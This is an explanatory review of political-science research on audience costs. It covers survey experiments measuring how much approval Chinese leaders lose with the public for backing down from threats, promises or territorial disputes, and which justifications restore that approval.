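# Survey experiments on what Chinese leaders lose with the public by backing down in international disputes

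## What the public cost of backing down is and how experiments measure it

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses at home by making a public threat or promise and not following through, compared with never having made it. Most of the early research concerned democracies, where voters can remove a leader. Since 2014, researchers have also surveyed thousands of people in China, asking them to judge invented or real disputes in which their government threatens, holds firm or gives way.

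If Chinese citizens would turn against leaders who threaten and then retreat, Beijing has a domestic reason to stand firm even where a compromise would serve the country better, and foreign governments have a reason to take its threats seriously. If they would not, or if a decent explanation would calm them, Chinese leaders have more room to compromise than the nationalism of Chinese public debate might suggest.

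### Why punishment at home can make a threat credible abroad

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) gave the theory its standard form. The theory addresses the problem of bluffing. Each government in a dispute wants the other to think it is ready to fight, so each has a reason to say so whether or not it is true. If empty threats carry no penalty, a threat conveys almost no information, and the other side can ignore it.

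Fearon's answer was that leaders are punished at home for backing down from a public confrontation. In his model, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the confrontation has run. As a made-up example, suppose a leader values quietly conceding at 0 and war at −10. This leader will not fight, and a foreign government that knows this can disregard any threat. Now suppose citizens would punish a retreat from a public threat, and the leader values that punishment at −15. Once the leader has made the threat, retreating (−15) is worse than fighting (−10), so the leader will now fight.

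A second leader, for whom war is worth −40, would still back down and would lose the additional 15 for having made a public threat. This leader does better to stay quiet unless the other side seems likely to back down. A foreign government that hears a public threat can therefore infer that it is probably not facing such a leader. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) uses the same comparison to explain why a threat is credible when backing down would leave the leader worse off than fighting. If *w* is the value of war, *c* the value of conceding and *a* the audience cost, a leader who has said nothing fights when *w* > *c*, and a leader who has made a public threat fights when *w* > *c* − *a*. When *a* is larger, more leaders would carry out their threats.

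Fearon's model became famous for two results. Once a crisis has begun, the visible balance of military power has no direct effect, because both governments took it into account before they entered. The outcome depends instead on which leader's domestic audience would punish a retreat more harshly. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, because elected leaders cannot control whether voters punish them for retreating, as dictators largely can with their own publics.

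### Audiences without elections

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, objected that this picture of dictators is a caricature based on men like Saddam Hussein. Most authoritarian leaders need the support of other powerful people who can remove them. Weeks set three conditions for an audience cost to work as a signal, none of which requires elections. Some domestic group must have the means and the incentive to punish the leader. That group must consider backing down from a threat worse than conceding without making one. Foreigners must also be able to see that punishment is possible.

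The first condition depends mostly on whether insiders can coordinate. Every insider might prefer a new leader, but someone who moves alone risks prison, so each will act only if enough others do. They therefore need to be able to sound each other out safely. Weeks's main example is the fall of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The plotters waited until they had secured the KGB and majorities in the Central Committee and the Presidium, the party's top bodies. Khrushchev had no police force of his own and did not find out in time. Nearly all the senior officials kept their posts afterwards, which gave them little reason to protect him. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of the Politburo and filled high offices with relatives, and nobody could hold him to his word.

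Weeks concluded that stable single-party and military regimes should generate audience costs about as well as democracies do, and that "personalist" regimes, where one person controls the security services and appointments, should not. Her statistical analysis of militarised disputes between states supported this, since democracies had no significant advantage over most types of autocracy. The third condition is easy to meet because foreign governments only need to know that the leader could fall, and in a stable regime they can learn this from past removals and purges rather than opinion polls.

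Weeks offered the least evidence for the second condition. She gave two reasons why an audience might dislike a retreat: it damages the country's reputation, and so its bargaining power next time, or it exposes the leader as incompetent. She saw no reason why people in autocracies should care less about either. This is plausible, but the experimental evidence she could cite came from Americans. The Chinese experiments fill this gap, although their respondents are ordinary citizens and the audience in Weeks's argument is party insiders. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, proposed street protest as a link between the two groups, since protests are dangerous for a government to allow and politically damaging to suppress. Opinion surveys alone can't settle whether China today meets the first and third conditions.

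### Measuring the cost with a survey

Audience costs are hard to measure from the historical record. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) explain in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down will avoid doing so, which means the punishments that would support the theory do not happen. The leaders who do back down are likely to be those who expected to escape punishment. Counting how many leaders lost office after backing down would therefore understate audience costs, perhaps badly.

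A survey experiment gets around this because the researcher, not the leader, decides who backs down. Respondents read a short scenario, called a vignette, and then judge the leader in it. A computer randomly assigns each respondent one of several versions, which makes the groups roughly similar in age, nationalism and other traits. If one group disapproves more than another, the difference must come from the text or from sampling error. With 200 people in each group, chance alone can shift the gap between two groups by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and with 1,000 in each, by about 4. One version serves as the control, the baseline against which the others are compared. The choice of control determines what the experiment measures, and much of the later disagreement stems from that choice.

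Nearly all later work copies or amends the design in Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), including the first Chinese replication, by Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*. Tomz asked American adults to imagine that one country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Four details of the background varied at random:

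- a dictator or an elected government led the attacker;
- it wanted power and resources, or was pursuing an old feud;
- its military was strong or weak;
- its victory would hurt American interests or leave them untouched.

That makes sixteen possible backgrounds, which were meant to show whether any cost appeared across many kinds of crisis or only in one unusual story.

Respondents then read what the president did. In the control version, the president stayed out. In the other four, the president got involved but backed down after making a verbal threat, showing military force, using force without American deaths, or using force with American deaths. The invader took the neighbouring country in every version. Respondents said whether they approved, disapproved or did neither, and then how strongly they felt or which way they leaned.

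The measure is a subtraction:

**audience cost = share disapproving after threat and retreat − share disapproving after staying out**

Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher for a president who made a verbal threat and dropped it than for one who stayed out. The difference rose with each step of escalation and reached 32 points in the scenario where Americans had died. Tomz found the effect among people of many backgrounds, and especially among politically active citizens, who are most able to act on their disapproval.

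The 16-point figure better isolates the effect of breaking a threat, because the two groups behind it differ only in whether the president did so. In both, the United States sends no troops and the neighbour falls. In the version with casualties, soldiers also die for nothing, and a respondent could be angry about that without caring whether presidents keep their word.

Tomz's design also left out the outcome in which the president makes a threat and then carries it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that a threat's credibility depends on how the public would judge fighting compared with retreating, since those are the leader's only choices once the threat is made. If the public would punish a war just as heavily, a 16-point penalty for retreat gives the leader no reason to fight. Trager and Vavreck's two large experiments measured presidential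 approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

### Broken words and unwanted fights

Adding a group that reads about a leader who follows through also makes it possible to take the audience cost apart. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that Tomz's subtraction mixes two complaints. Some people object that the leader said one thing and did another. Others object that the leader threatened force in the first place, and would have objected even if the threat had been carried out. Kertzer and Brutger called the second a belligerence cost. With three groups the researcher can separate them:

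- **inconsistency cost** = share disapproving after threat and retreat − share disapproving after threat and follow-through
- **belligerence cost** = share disapproving after threat and follow-through − share disapproving after staying out

Adding the two lines cancels out the follow-through group and leaves the threat-and-retreat group minus the staying-out group, which is Tomz's audience cost. Very different parts can add up to the same total, as two invented publics show.

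| Invented public | Disapprove: stayed out | Disapprove: threatened, fought | Disapprove: threatened, retreated | Belligerence cost | Inconsistency cost | Audience cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary of foreign wars | 30% | 40% | 46% | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Keen on firmness | 30% | 20% | 46% | −10 | 26 | 16 |

An experiment like Tomz's would yield a figure of 16 points for both publics. But a leader who has made a threat gains only 6 points with the first public by carrying it out, compared with 26 points with the second, so threats made in front of the second public are far more credible. One number in the table is negative because getting involved earns approval when people want their government to act.

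Kertzer and Brutger concluded from their experiments that standard studies may overstate how much people care about consistency, and that the cost of backing down depends heavily on whose support the leader needs. In a follow-up, *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) divided respondents by their general predispositions about foreign affairs. Hawks, who tend to favor a hard line, worried that inconsistency would hurt the country's reputation. Doves worried just as much that the country would get a reputation for belligerence and meddling.

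The inconsistency cost also reflects whether people prefer fighting to letting the invader win, because only the leader who follows through has fought. One way to check is to reverse the promise. If citizens dislike broken promises as such, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Jack Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that Americans did. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes how other researchers repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. Respondents again penalized a leader who dropped a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out than of one who behaved consistently. This is only one replication, but it suggests that part of what looks like a taste for consistency is a dislike of retreat.

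A leader who threatens and then does nothing may also lose approval by looking incompetent. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) calls this loss an incompetence cost and argues that existing experiments overestimate audience costs by including it. The distinction may not matter much to a leader worried about approval, which falls either way, but it affects how the leader can defend the retreat. Showing that the retreat was sensible answers the charge of incompetence, but does much less to answer the charge of breaking a promise.

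### Do citizens punish the broken threat or the concession?

Sceptics went further and doubted that broken threats matter much in real politics. In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided making threats too explicit to back out of. Citizens cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matched earlier statements, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public already wanted a hard line. The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar view in 2012 after examining a dozen older great-power crises. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, he found no evidence of audience costs in them.

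Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco reply that careful leaders keep such cases out of the historical record. This reply has some force, but it is not enough on its own, because a theory whose evidence always stays hidden is hard to test. Tomz's control group provides a better reply. His respondents read about the same final result whether or not the president had made a threat, but they disapproved more when he had made one, so they were not judging by the result alone.

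There is also a theoretical answer to the sceptics. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, agree that citizens want good outcomes. But citizens can use reward and punishment as tools, so they need not punish an act in proportion to how much they dislike it. Someone who would privately welcome a retreat may still be better off in a country that punishes retreats, because its threats then work more often and it has to fight less. It is doubtful that survey respondents reason like this, but the argument does show that citizens can care about outcomes and still punish broken threats.

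One of Snyder and Borghard's findings still holds after these replies, and it matters most for China. They observed that citizens' concern for national honour and for their country's reputation for resolve (how likely others think it is to stand firm, given its past conduct) depended little on whether the leader had made an explicit threat. People can therefore be angry that their country gave in even if nobody had promised that it would stand firm.

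Suppose a foreign government demands that China pull its ships out of disputed waters, and Beijing, having threatened nothing, pulls them out. No word has been broken, so the audience cost is zero by definition. The government may still lose a great deal of approval. This loss is a cost of yielding, the approval lost by conceding to a foreign demand whether or not anything was promised beforehand, and measuring it takes a different control group:

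**cost of yielding = share disapproving after conceding − share disapproving after refusing the demand**

Suppose that 20% of respondents disapprove when Beijing refuses to concede, 50% when it concedes without having threatened anything, and 58% when it threatens and then concedes. Conceding raises disapproval by 30 points, and breaking a threat adds another 8, which is the audience cost. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups could easily attribute the whole 38-point gap to the empty threat.

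This problem is small in Tomz's scenario about a distant invasion, because staying out of other people's wars is normal for a government. In a dispute over territory that China claims, or over a demand addressed to Beijing, the government cannot stay out, and every alternative to firmness is some form of giving in. A government can avoid an audience cost by not making the threat, but to avoid a cost of yielding it has to refuse the demand, get something in return, or find an explanation that its citizens will accept. Fearon's mechanism depends only on the audience cost. A public that hates concessions may make a government stubborn before anyone has spoken, but a public threat makes the government more believable only if breaking it would lose the government additional public support.

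## Disapproval of threats and promises that are not kept

In 2014 the political scientists Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen gave Chinese respondents Tomz's invasion story, with China in place of the United States. They doubted that this story suited China, so in 2015 they tried a second one, about a promise to the United Nations. In *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, Li and Chen (2021) concluded from the answers of 5,375 adults that empty threats and promises expose the Chinese government to substantial disapproval. The figures below come from the 2018 preprint, which has the same number of respondents and main conclusion, though individual numbers may have changed before publication.

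SoJump, a Chinese online market-research firm, recruited the respondents from the 2.6 million people who had signed up for its panel. The respondents were younger, better educated and more urban than the Chinese population.

### The invasion story

Li and Chen changed little in Tomz's text and varied the same details of the background. A fifth of the respondents read that the Chinese government stayed out, and the rest read about one of the four kinds of retreat. The first wave, in February 2014, had 1,037 respondents, and the second, in October, had 2,224. The table shows how much more disapproval Li and Chen report for each kind of retreat than for staying out, in percentage points.

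| China backed down after | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Both waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| a verbal threat | 5.6 | 14 | 12 |
| a display of force | 5.2 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| using force, no Chinese deaths | 2.3 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| using force, with Chinese deaths | 15 | 12 | 13 |

A dropped verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 points in the two waves combined, compared with 16 in Tomz's American survey. The estimate was 5.6 points in the first wave, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 14 in the second. Only about 200 people read each version in the first wave, so its estimate could easily be 10 points out, and the difference between the waves need not mean that Chinese opinion hardened between February and October. The combined estimate has a margin of about 5 points either way, so it is good evidence that dropping a threat raises disapproval, but poor evidence that Chinese respondents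 forgive it more readily than Americans do.

Across all five versions, 40.7% of respondents disapproved of the government's actions. Working back from that average, about 33% must have disapproved when China stayed out and about 45% when it made a verbal threat and dropped it. These rates are high for a survey about people's own government in a one-party state, and Li and Chen take them as a sign that respondents felt able to criticise.

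The extra disapproval came mostly from the neutral category, which shrank by 7.6 points. Approval fell by only 4.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In the American survey, most of the loss was in approval. Li and Chen infer that the Chinese government's supporters did not much mind the retreat and that neutral people turned against the government. This may be right, but different people read each version, so the survey shows only the totals in each group. The totals would look the same if some supporters had become neutral while a larger number of neutral people became critics.

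In China, the audience cost of backing down was lower after a display of force, or after fighting without casualties, than after a verbal threat alone, and Chinese deaths only brought it back to the level for a verbal threat. This is surprising because one would expect the cost to rise the further a government has gone before retreating, and in Tomz's survey it reached 32 points when American soldiers had died. Li and Chen suggest that the public gives the government credit for showing force, which offsets part of the blame for backing down. In Kertzer and Brutger's terms, the belligerence cost would be negative and would hide a larger inconsistency cost. Li and Chen could not check this, because nobody in these two waves read about a government that carried out its threat.

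The dip may also be due to chance, which can shift the gap between two groups of this size by about 5 points, roughly the depth of the dip. Both waves show it, which is slight evidence that it is real. The evidence against a steep rise is much stronger, because the Chinese and American figures for a retreat after soldiers have died differ by 19 points. Li and Chen conclude that Chinese leaders may have more room for manoeuvre than democratic ones once a confrontation is under way. They also warn that a government that loses so little by sending ships and then recalling them may act more aggressively early in a crisis.

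Li and Chen found an audience cost with every background they tried. When they pooled the four kinds of retreat, it ranged from 6.6 to 12 points. It was smallest in the story where the invader's victory would hurt China's economy and security, probably because staying out was already less popular in that story. The audience cost is what remains after subtracting the disapproval of staying out, so it can be small even if people are angrier about a retreat when their own interests are at stake.

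### Age, education and party membership

The same subtraction makes differences between groups of respondents easy to misread. Pooling the four retreats again, Li and Chen found an audience cost of 14 points among people aged 30 and over and 4.9 points among younger people. They suggest that the patriotic education campaign of the 1990s made the younger generation less critical of the government.

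Yet other surveys show that young Chinese people are more hawkish than their elders. *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (Kelley, 2019) describes Jessica Chen Weiss's comparison of five surveys from 1998 to 2016, in which younger people held tougher views on foreign policy. *Testimony by Jessica Chen Weiss, Cornell University* (Weiss, 2019), a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes the young hawks as people who grew up after the same patriotic education campaign.

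Both findings can be true. In an invented example, 45% of younger people disapprove when China stays out and 50% when it threatens and then retreats, compared with 28% and 42% of older people. The audience cost is then 5 points among the young and 14 among the old, although the young disapprove more in both cases. The preprint gives only the difference for each age group. A low audience cost can mean that people forgive a broken threat, or that they disapprove almost as much when the government does nothing.

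The remaining comparisons are weaker. The audience cost was 10 points among graduates and 3.8 among people without a degree, but only 57 people without a degree read the version in which China stayed out, so the 3.8 could be wrong by 14 points in either direction. Men (12 points) and women (7.9) did not differ reliably.

Li and Chen found the result for Communist Party members the most intriguing. Leaders who backed down lost 6.3 points among members and 11 among everyone else, which Li and Chen read as casting some doubt on Weeks's argument that insiders hold leaders to their word in single-party regimes. But with 161 party members in the control group, chance could easily produce a gap of about 5 points. Weeks was also writing about people who can remove a leader. Li and Chen cite an estimate that fewer than five hundred people choose the party's leaders, and it is unlikely that any of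 them took the SoJump survey. The views of ordinary members therefore have little bearing on Weeks's argument in either direction.

### A promise to the United Nations

Tomz wrote his story for Americans, who could think of many times their country had intervened abroad, but Chinese respondents had fewer examples to draw on. Li and Chen point out that the nearest cases in China's history are the wars in Korea and Vietnam, with the United States cast as the invader, and that Chinese officials profess a policy of non-intervention. Chinese respondents may have found it strange that China would threaten to force one unnamed country out of another.

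The third wave, in May 2015, therefore used a story closer to what China does. A war between two countries has caused a humanitarian crisis, the United Nations has passed a resolution to send peacekeepers, and the Chinese government must decide whether to take part. As before, the background varied in who had started the war and why, how much China would have to contribute, and whether the mission's failure would hurt Chinese interests. The 2,114 respondents then read one of four endings. China stayed neutral and sent nobody, promised peacekeepers and sent them, promised peacekeepers and sent none, or sent them and withdrew them halfway through. In all four endings, the mission failed and the crisis got worse.

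| What China did | Disapproval compared with staying out |
|---|---|
| promised peacekeepers and sent them | −0.1 |
| promised peacekeepers and sent none | +7.3 |
| sent peacekeepers and withdrew them midway | +10 |

This time there is a group that read about a kept promise, so the audience cost can come apart in the way the previous section described. For the empty promise:

- **belligerence cost** = −0.1 (promise kept, compared with staying out)
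- **inconsistency cost** = 7.3 − (−0.1) = 7.4 (promise broken, compared with promise kept)
- **audience cost** = −0.1 + 7.4 = 7.3

Nearly all of the cost comes from inconsistency. "Belligerence" is an awkward word for joining a peacekeeping mission, and a belligerence cost of about zero means only that respondents were no less happy with a government that took part than with one that stayed at home. It does not measure how they would judge a government that carried out a threat of war. For the withdrawal, the same calculation gives an inconsistency cost of about 10 points. Li and Chen remark that people seemed to dislike withdrawing midway even more than never going, but the difference of under 3 points is too small to rely on.

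This is clearer evidence that respondents dislike broken promises as such than a story about a military threat could provide, because other explanations for their disapproval are less plausible here. The mission failed whatever China did, so respondents could not prefer the kept promise for its results. On average, they also did not prefer taking part to staying out. No foreign government was demanding anything of China, so there was no concession to resent.

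This is only an average, though. Some people may have wanted China to take part while others wanted it to stay out, and their responses may have cancelled out. The written answers suggest that some people held each view.

The peacekeeping story also weakens Li and Chen's conclusion from the year before that the government's supporters were indifferent to broken commitments in general. Approval had hardly fallen in the invasion story, but in the peacekeeping story it fell by 10 points when China backed down, while the neutral group barely changed. The peacekeeping decision was more popular overall, with 47.5% approving and 20.6% disapproving across the four versions, so there was perhaps more approval to lose.

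### The reasons respondents gave

Li and Chen asked third-wave respondents to write why they approved or disapproved. Of the 1,057 people who read that China had backed down, 264 disapproved, and 256 of those gave usable answers. About 62% of these answers concerned China's international reputation and credibility. Respondents complained of an "inconsistent attitude" and an "unfulfilled promise", and several wrote that countries lose others' trust when they go back on their word. One argued that the government must have weighed the pros and cons before deciding to take part, so it should have stuck to its decision.

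Another 19% said that the failure of the mission would hurt China's security and economy, and many of them had read the version that included this claim. A further 13% thought China should have taken part because it was right. They mentioned its permanent seat on the UN Security Council, or wrote that a "responsible great power" should help in humanitarian emergencies. Among the few remaining answers was the opposite complaint, from a respondent who listed China's unsolved problems, including the disputed islands, corruption, pollution and conflicts between patients and doctors, and asked why the government was "meddling in other countries' affairs".

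Li and Chen compared these reasons with those given by people who disapproved when China had stayed out. In that group, 58% of the reasons concerned duty and 28% concerned China's interests. Neither kind of reason became more common when the government broke a promise, so Li and Chen conclude that damage to China's reputation is the main source of the audience cost.

The conclusion is reasonable, but 62% overstates the effect of reputation. The people who cited it make up 15% of everyone who read that China had backed down, whereas the audience cost in this group was only 8.7 points, so some of them would have disapproved even if the government had promised nothing. These were probably people who believe that a great power should help, and who complained about the broken promise instead because that was easier. As a share of all readers, complaints about duty fell from roughly 9% when China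 stayed out to about 3% when it broke a promise, while complaints about its interests stayed at about 5%.

At the end of the survey, Li and Chen asked all respondents how they saw national reputation and whether countries need to honour their commitments. About 78% said that reputation is very important and that countries must honour their commitments. The question is rather leading, so the less common answers are more interesting. 17% said it depends on the situation, and 5% put the national interest above everything else. One of the sceptics observed that the United States breaks its commitments and is still powerful.

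These respondents were concerned with their country's reputation for reliability, meaning that it keeps its promises, which differs from a reputation for resolve. A government that drops a military threat damages both. One that gives way to a foreign demand, having promised nothing, damages only its reputation for resolve, and one that breaks a cooperative promise, as in the peacekeeping story, mostly damages its reputation for reliability. The written answers in Li and Chen's study are good evidence that Chinese respondents care about reliability, but they cannot show how much the same people would mind their country looking weak, because the story has no adversary.

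### Explicit threats and bluster

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments on China's own territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical dispute, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. In both, respondents said whether they approved of their government's performance. The respondents were internet users from across the country, surveyed between October 2015 and March 2016 (Weiss 2016, *Here’s what China’s people really think about the South China Sea*).

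People disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. This agrees with Li and Chen's result and extends it to the kind of dispute in which a real crisis is most likely. The added disapproval is an audience cost rather than disapproval of yielding itself, because the comparison is between inaction with and without the threat.

Weiss and Dafoe's other main finding was that people approved of the government's threats when they were vague, even though no action followed. They call such threats "bluster". In her 2019 testimony, Weiss described bluster as tough but vague talk that conveys strength to a domestic audience without military action. Her example was the Air Defense Identification Zone that China declared over the East China Sea in 2013. In such a zone, a government tells foreign aircraft to identify themselves.

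Tough talk can help or hurt a Chinese leader, depending on how definite it is. The threat in the 2014 invasion scenario was explicit, because the government said it would push an invader out of a country, which either happens or does not.

### Why a vague threat costs less

Two things happen when a government talks tough and then does nothing. The words may earn approval, and the failure to act on them may lose some:

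**change in approval = approval earned by the words − approval lost by not acting on them**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vague warning gains a leader 6 points of approval and loses 1, for a net gain of 5, while an explicit threat gains 8 and loses 15, for a net loss of 7. Weiss and Dafoe measured the net effect, which is positive for bluster and negative for an explicit threat. Their results are compatible with a public that likes both kinds of talk and objects only when an explicit threat is not carried out.

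Unsurprisingly, words alone can win some approval. Weiss writes that the respondents approved of symbolic expressions of the government's resolve. Somebody who is angry about foreign ships near an island values hearing the government express that anger in strong language, whatever happens to the ships. It is harder to explain why the government loses so much less approval when the threat is vague.

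One reason is that it is hard to tell whether a government has carried out a vague threat. If a government says it will fire on any ship that crosses a line, and the navy holds its fire when one does, everyone can see that the threat was not carried out. But if the government warns only of serious consequences, a diplomatic protest or a cancelled visit might count, and officials can always say that the consequences are still to come.

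Another reason is disappointed expectations. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021), a dissertation on Chinese public opinion and foreign policy, links public disapproval of backing down to "reference points", the outcomes against which people measure gains and losses. After an explicit threat citizens expect more, so the same retreat disappoints them more. A vague warning presumably raises expectations less. On this account, people compare what they got with what they had been led to hope for, and can be disappointed even if they do not care about consistency.

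If people disapprove of unkept explicit threats because they can check them, a government could safely raise hopes as high as it liked, so long as it never named an act or a date. But if they disapprove because they are disappointed, bluster becomes dangerous once people believe it. A survey could help separate the two explanations by asking respondents what they expect their government to do before telling them how the story ends. If a vague threat raised expectations as much as an explicit one, and respondents still forgave the inaction that followed it, disappointment could not be the explanation.

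Neither explanation covers how long the effect lasts. A respondent who approves of a strong statement in one survey may feel differently about the tenth. Kelley quotes Weiss's own warning that the government needs to be prudent to avoid creating expectations it cannot meet.

### What this leaves the government free to say

In July 2016 an international tribunal found that China's expansive claims in the South China Sea had no legal basis. The Chinese government called the ruling "null and void". According to Weiss, state media told the public that the best response was to ignore the verdict, while insisting that China was ready to take whatever measures were necessary to stop "any provocation whatsoever" by the United States and its allies. The threat specified neither the measures nor the provocation, which left the government a lot of latitude. If Weiss and Dafoe are right, the government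 could expect such a statement to help it at home even if it took no action.

About 60% of the people whom Weiss and Dafoe surveyed thought that a hypothetical international tribunal would give China a total or partial victory, and only 20% expected a total or partial loss. An adverse ruling would have come as a shock to most of them. Before a real tribunal ruled against China, Chinese officials and media repeatedly rejected its jurisdiction, and Weiss suggests that they may have done so to lessen the shock.

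A leader who can bluster without losing approval at home has more trouble making credible threats abroad. In the earlier example, the leader values war at −10 and a quiet concession at 0. An explicit threat with an audience cost of 15 commits the leader to fight, because backing down would be worth −15. A vague threat that earns approval has a negative audience cost. If that cost is −3, backing down is worth 3, and the leader has even less reason to fight than before the dispute began.

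Foreign governments should infer very little from vague tough talk by Chinese leaders, who can use it to win applause at home without committing themselves to act. They should learn more from an explicit threat. Leaders who say which line must not be crossed and what they will do if it is have given up the safety of being vague, so they are more likely to mean it.

Much of Beijing's behavior may reflect this restraint. Weiss told the House committee that the government had so far resisted the public's most hawkish demands and had shown that it was able and willing to withstand public disapproval or reduce it. She added that fear of such disapproval might lead the government to keep disputes from escalating, and to keep possible crises out of the news in case the public demanded a decisive victory. Vague language doesn't help a government once the public has openly made that demand.

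### Future success and past injustice

Weiss and Dafoe also tested two narratives that Chinese officials use about foreign policy. One justifies restraint now by pointing to future success. An official might say, for instance, that China is growing stronger every year and will get a better settlement if it waits. They found that this kind of narrative raised approval.

Telling the public "not yet" probably works for some of the same reasons as bluster. The government has not admitted that it gave anything up, and nobody can show that it is wrong until much later. This narrative also counters the suspicion that a leader who does nothing is incompetent, because it presents inaction as part of a plan. It fits a decision to leave a disputed island alone for now, since the claim survives, but it would be harder to use for a signed treaty that gave the island away.

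The other narrative recalls the injustices that China suffered at the hands of foreign powers from the 1840s to the 1940s, a period that official Chinese histories call the "national humiliation". Respondents whom Weiss and Dafoe reminded of this period were more likely to approve of the government's present foreign policy, although a reminder of old wrongs might be expected to make people impatient with a government that does not avenge them. A plausible explanation is that the reminder led respondents to compare the present with a century of invasion and unequal treaties, and almost any government of a strong and united China does well in that comparison.

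Reminders of more recent injuries have the opposite effect. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argued that leaders who call a foreign action a provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough, and two survey experiments supported this. In 2016, Weiss reported from this work that disapproval of the government rose when researchers reminded people that the United States had flown B-52 bombers through China's air zone in the East China Sea. The reminder also mentioned American reconnaissance flights near China, which continued despite Chinese warnings and led to the April 2001 collision that killed a Chinese fighter pilot.

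Weiss later used this same air zone as her example of bluster. Together, the two results show a weakness in vague threats that an experiment with a fixed ending can miss. However vague the government chooses to be, the other side can test the threat in public. Declaring a zone and doing nothing more may win approval, but when bombers fly through it and people hear about it, the government has to respond or look unable to.

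Dafoe and his co-authors also had evidence from real events. During their survey, the US Navy sent patrols through waters that China claims in the South China Sea, on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016, so they could compare people who answered before each patrol with people who answered after it. Approval of the government dipped both times. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the patrols were not assigned at random and other news may have moved opinion in the same weeks. But the second dip makes a coincidence less likely, and the results show that the effect does not depend on an invented story.

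Much of this loss comes from yielding itself, so careful wording beforehand doesn't protect against it. But the government has some control over whether people hear of an incident and what they call it. Chinese state media denounced the two American patrols as "provocative attempts" to infringe on the country's sovereignty, which by Dafoe and colleagues' account would have increased the pressure on their own government. Foreign governments have some control too. After the tribunal's ruling in 2016, Weiss advised the United States and its allies to act with as little publicity as possible and a clear legal rationale, because the more they trumpeted China's defeat, the more Beijing would feel driven to respond with more than bluster.

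## Which justifications make a retreat acceptable

Even a government that has kept its threats vague may have to back down in public and explain why to its citizens. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested five ways of handling such a retreat in a survey experiment in China in 2015. Four raised approval of the leader above the level for concessions alone. The fifth, backing down in the face of American military threats, lowered it.

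### A crisis over the Diaoyu Islands

The scenario was a hypothetical crisis between China and Japan over the Diaoyu Islands (Senkaku in Japanese), uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that Japan controls and China claims. Since the dispute is real, respondents already had opinions about it, as they could not about the unnamed invader in Tomz's story. According to Professor Kai Quek's faculty page at the University of Hong Kong, this was the first large-scale experiment in international security on managing a live dispute.

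Quek and Johnston took approval of a leader who made concessions as their baseline and compared it with approval of a leader who:

- pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force;
- invoked China's "peaceful identity";
- cited the costs of conflict to China's development;
- accepted mediation by the United Nations;
- backed down in the face of American military threats.

The effect of a justification is again a subtraction:

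**effect of a justification = approval of a retreat with the justification − approval of the same retreat without it**

The effect of a justification is how much of the lost approval a leader can win back by giving a reason, which is different from both an audience cost and a cost of yielding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people approve of a leader who stands firm, 30% of one who concedes without a reason, and 45% of one who concedes and gives a good reason. The reason wins back 15 points, but the leader is still 15 points worse off than if he had stood firm.

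Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024) ran a companion experiment in Japan, reported in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, in which Japan's government backs down in the same dispute. About 45% of respondents approved of backing down without any justification, and about 60% approved when the United Nations mediated. These figures come from a later Japanese experiment, Nguyen Cao's *To war or not to war* (2025), which used them for comparison. Because they describe Japanese opinion, they show only what size of gain is plausible in China.

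Many Chinese people also seem to have been open to compromise before anyone offered them a reason for it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Chinese Public Opinion on the East China and South China Seas* describes a survey by Andrew Chubb, a researcher on China's maritime disputes, in which solid majorities supported compromise and arbitration. The only policies that failed to win a majority were sending in troops and the official policy of shelving the disputes. People seem to have disliked both war and leaving the matter alone, which leaves a government plenty of options between the two.

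### Sanctions and mediation as substitutes for force

The pledge of sanctions and the acceptance of mediation both fall in that space. They change what the government does as well as what it says, so "justifications" is a slightly loose term for them. A respondent who approves more of a leader who turns to sanctions may not care about the explanation and simply think sanctions are a better policy than giving in.

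If the pledge of sanctions does make the retreat more acceptable, there are at least three possible reasons. Sanctions would hurt Japan, which may satisfy people who want it punished. They also show that the government has a plan, which counters the charge of incompetence. And a leader who promised a strong response can say that sanctions are one, so the promise is only partly broken. Quek and Johnston's result is consistent with all three. Repeating the experiment with purely symbolic sanctions would help to separate them. If approval rose as much when the sanctions did Japan no harm, a wish to punish Japan could not be the main reason.

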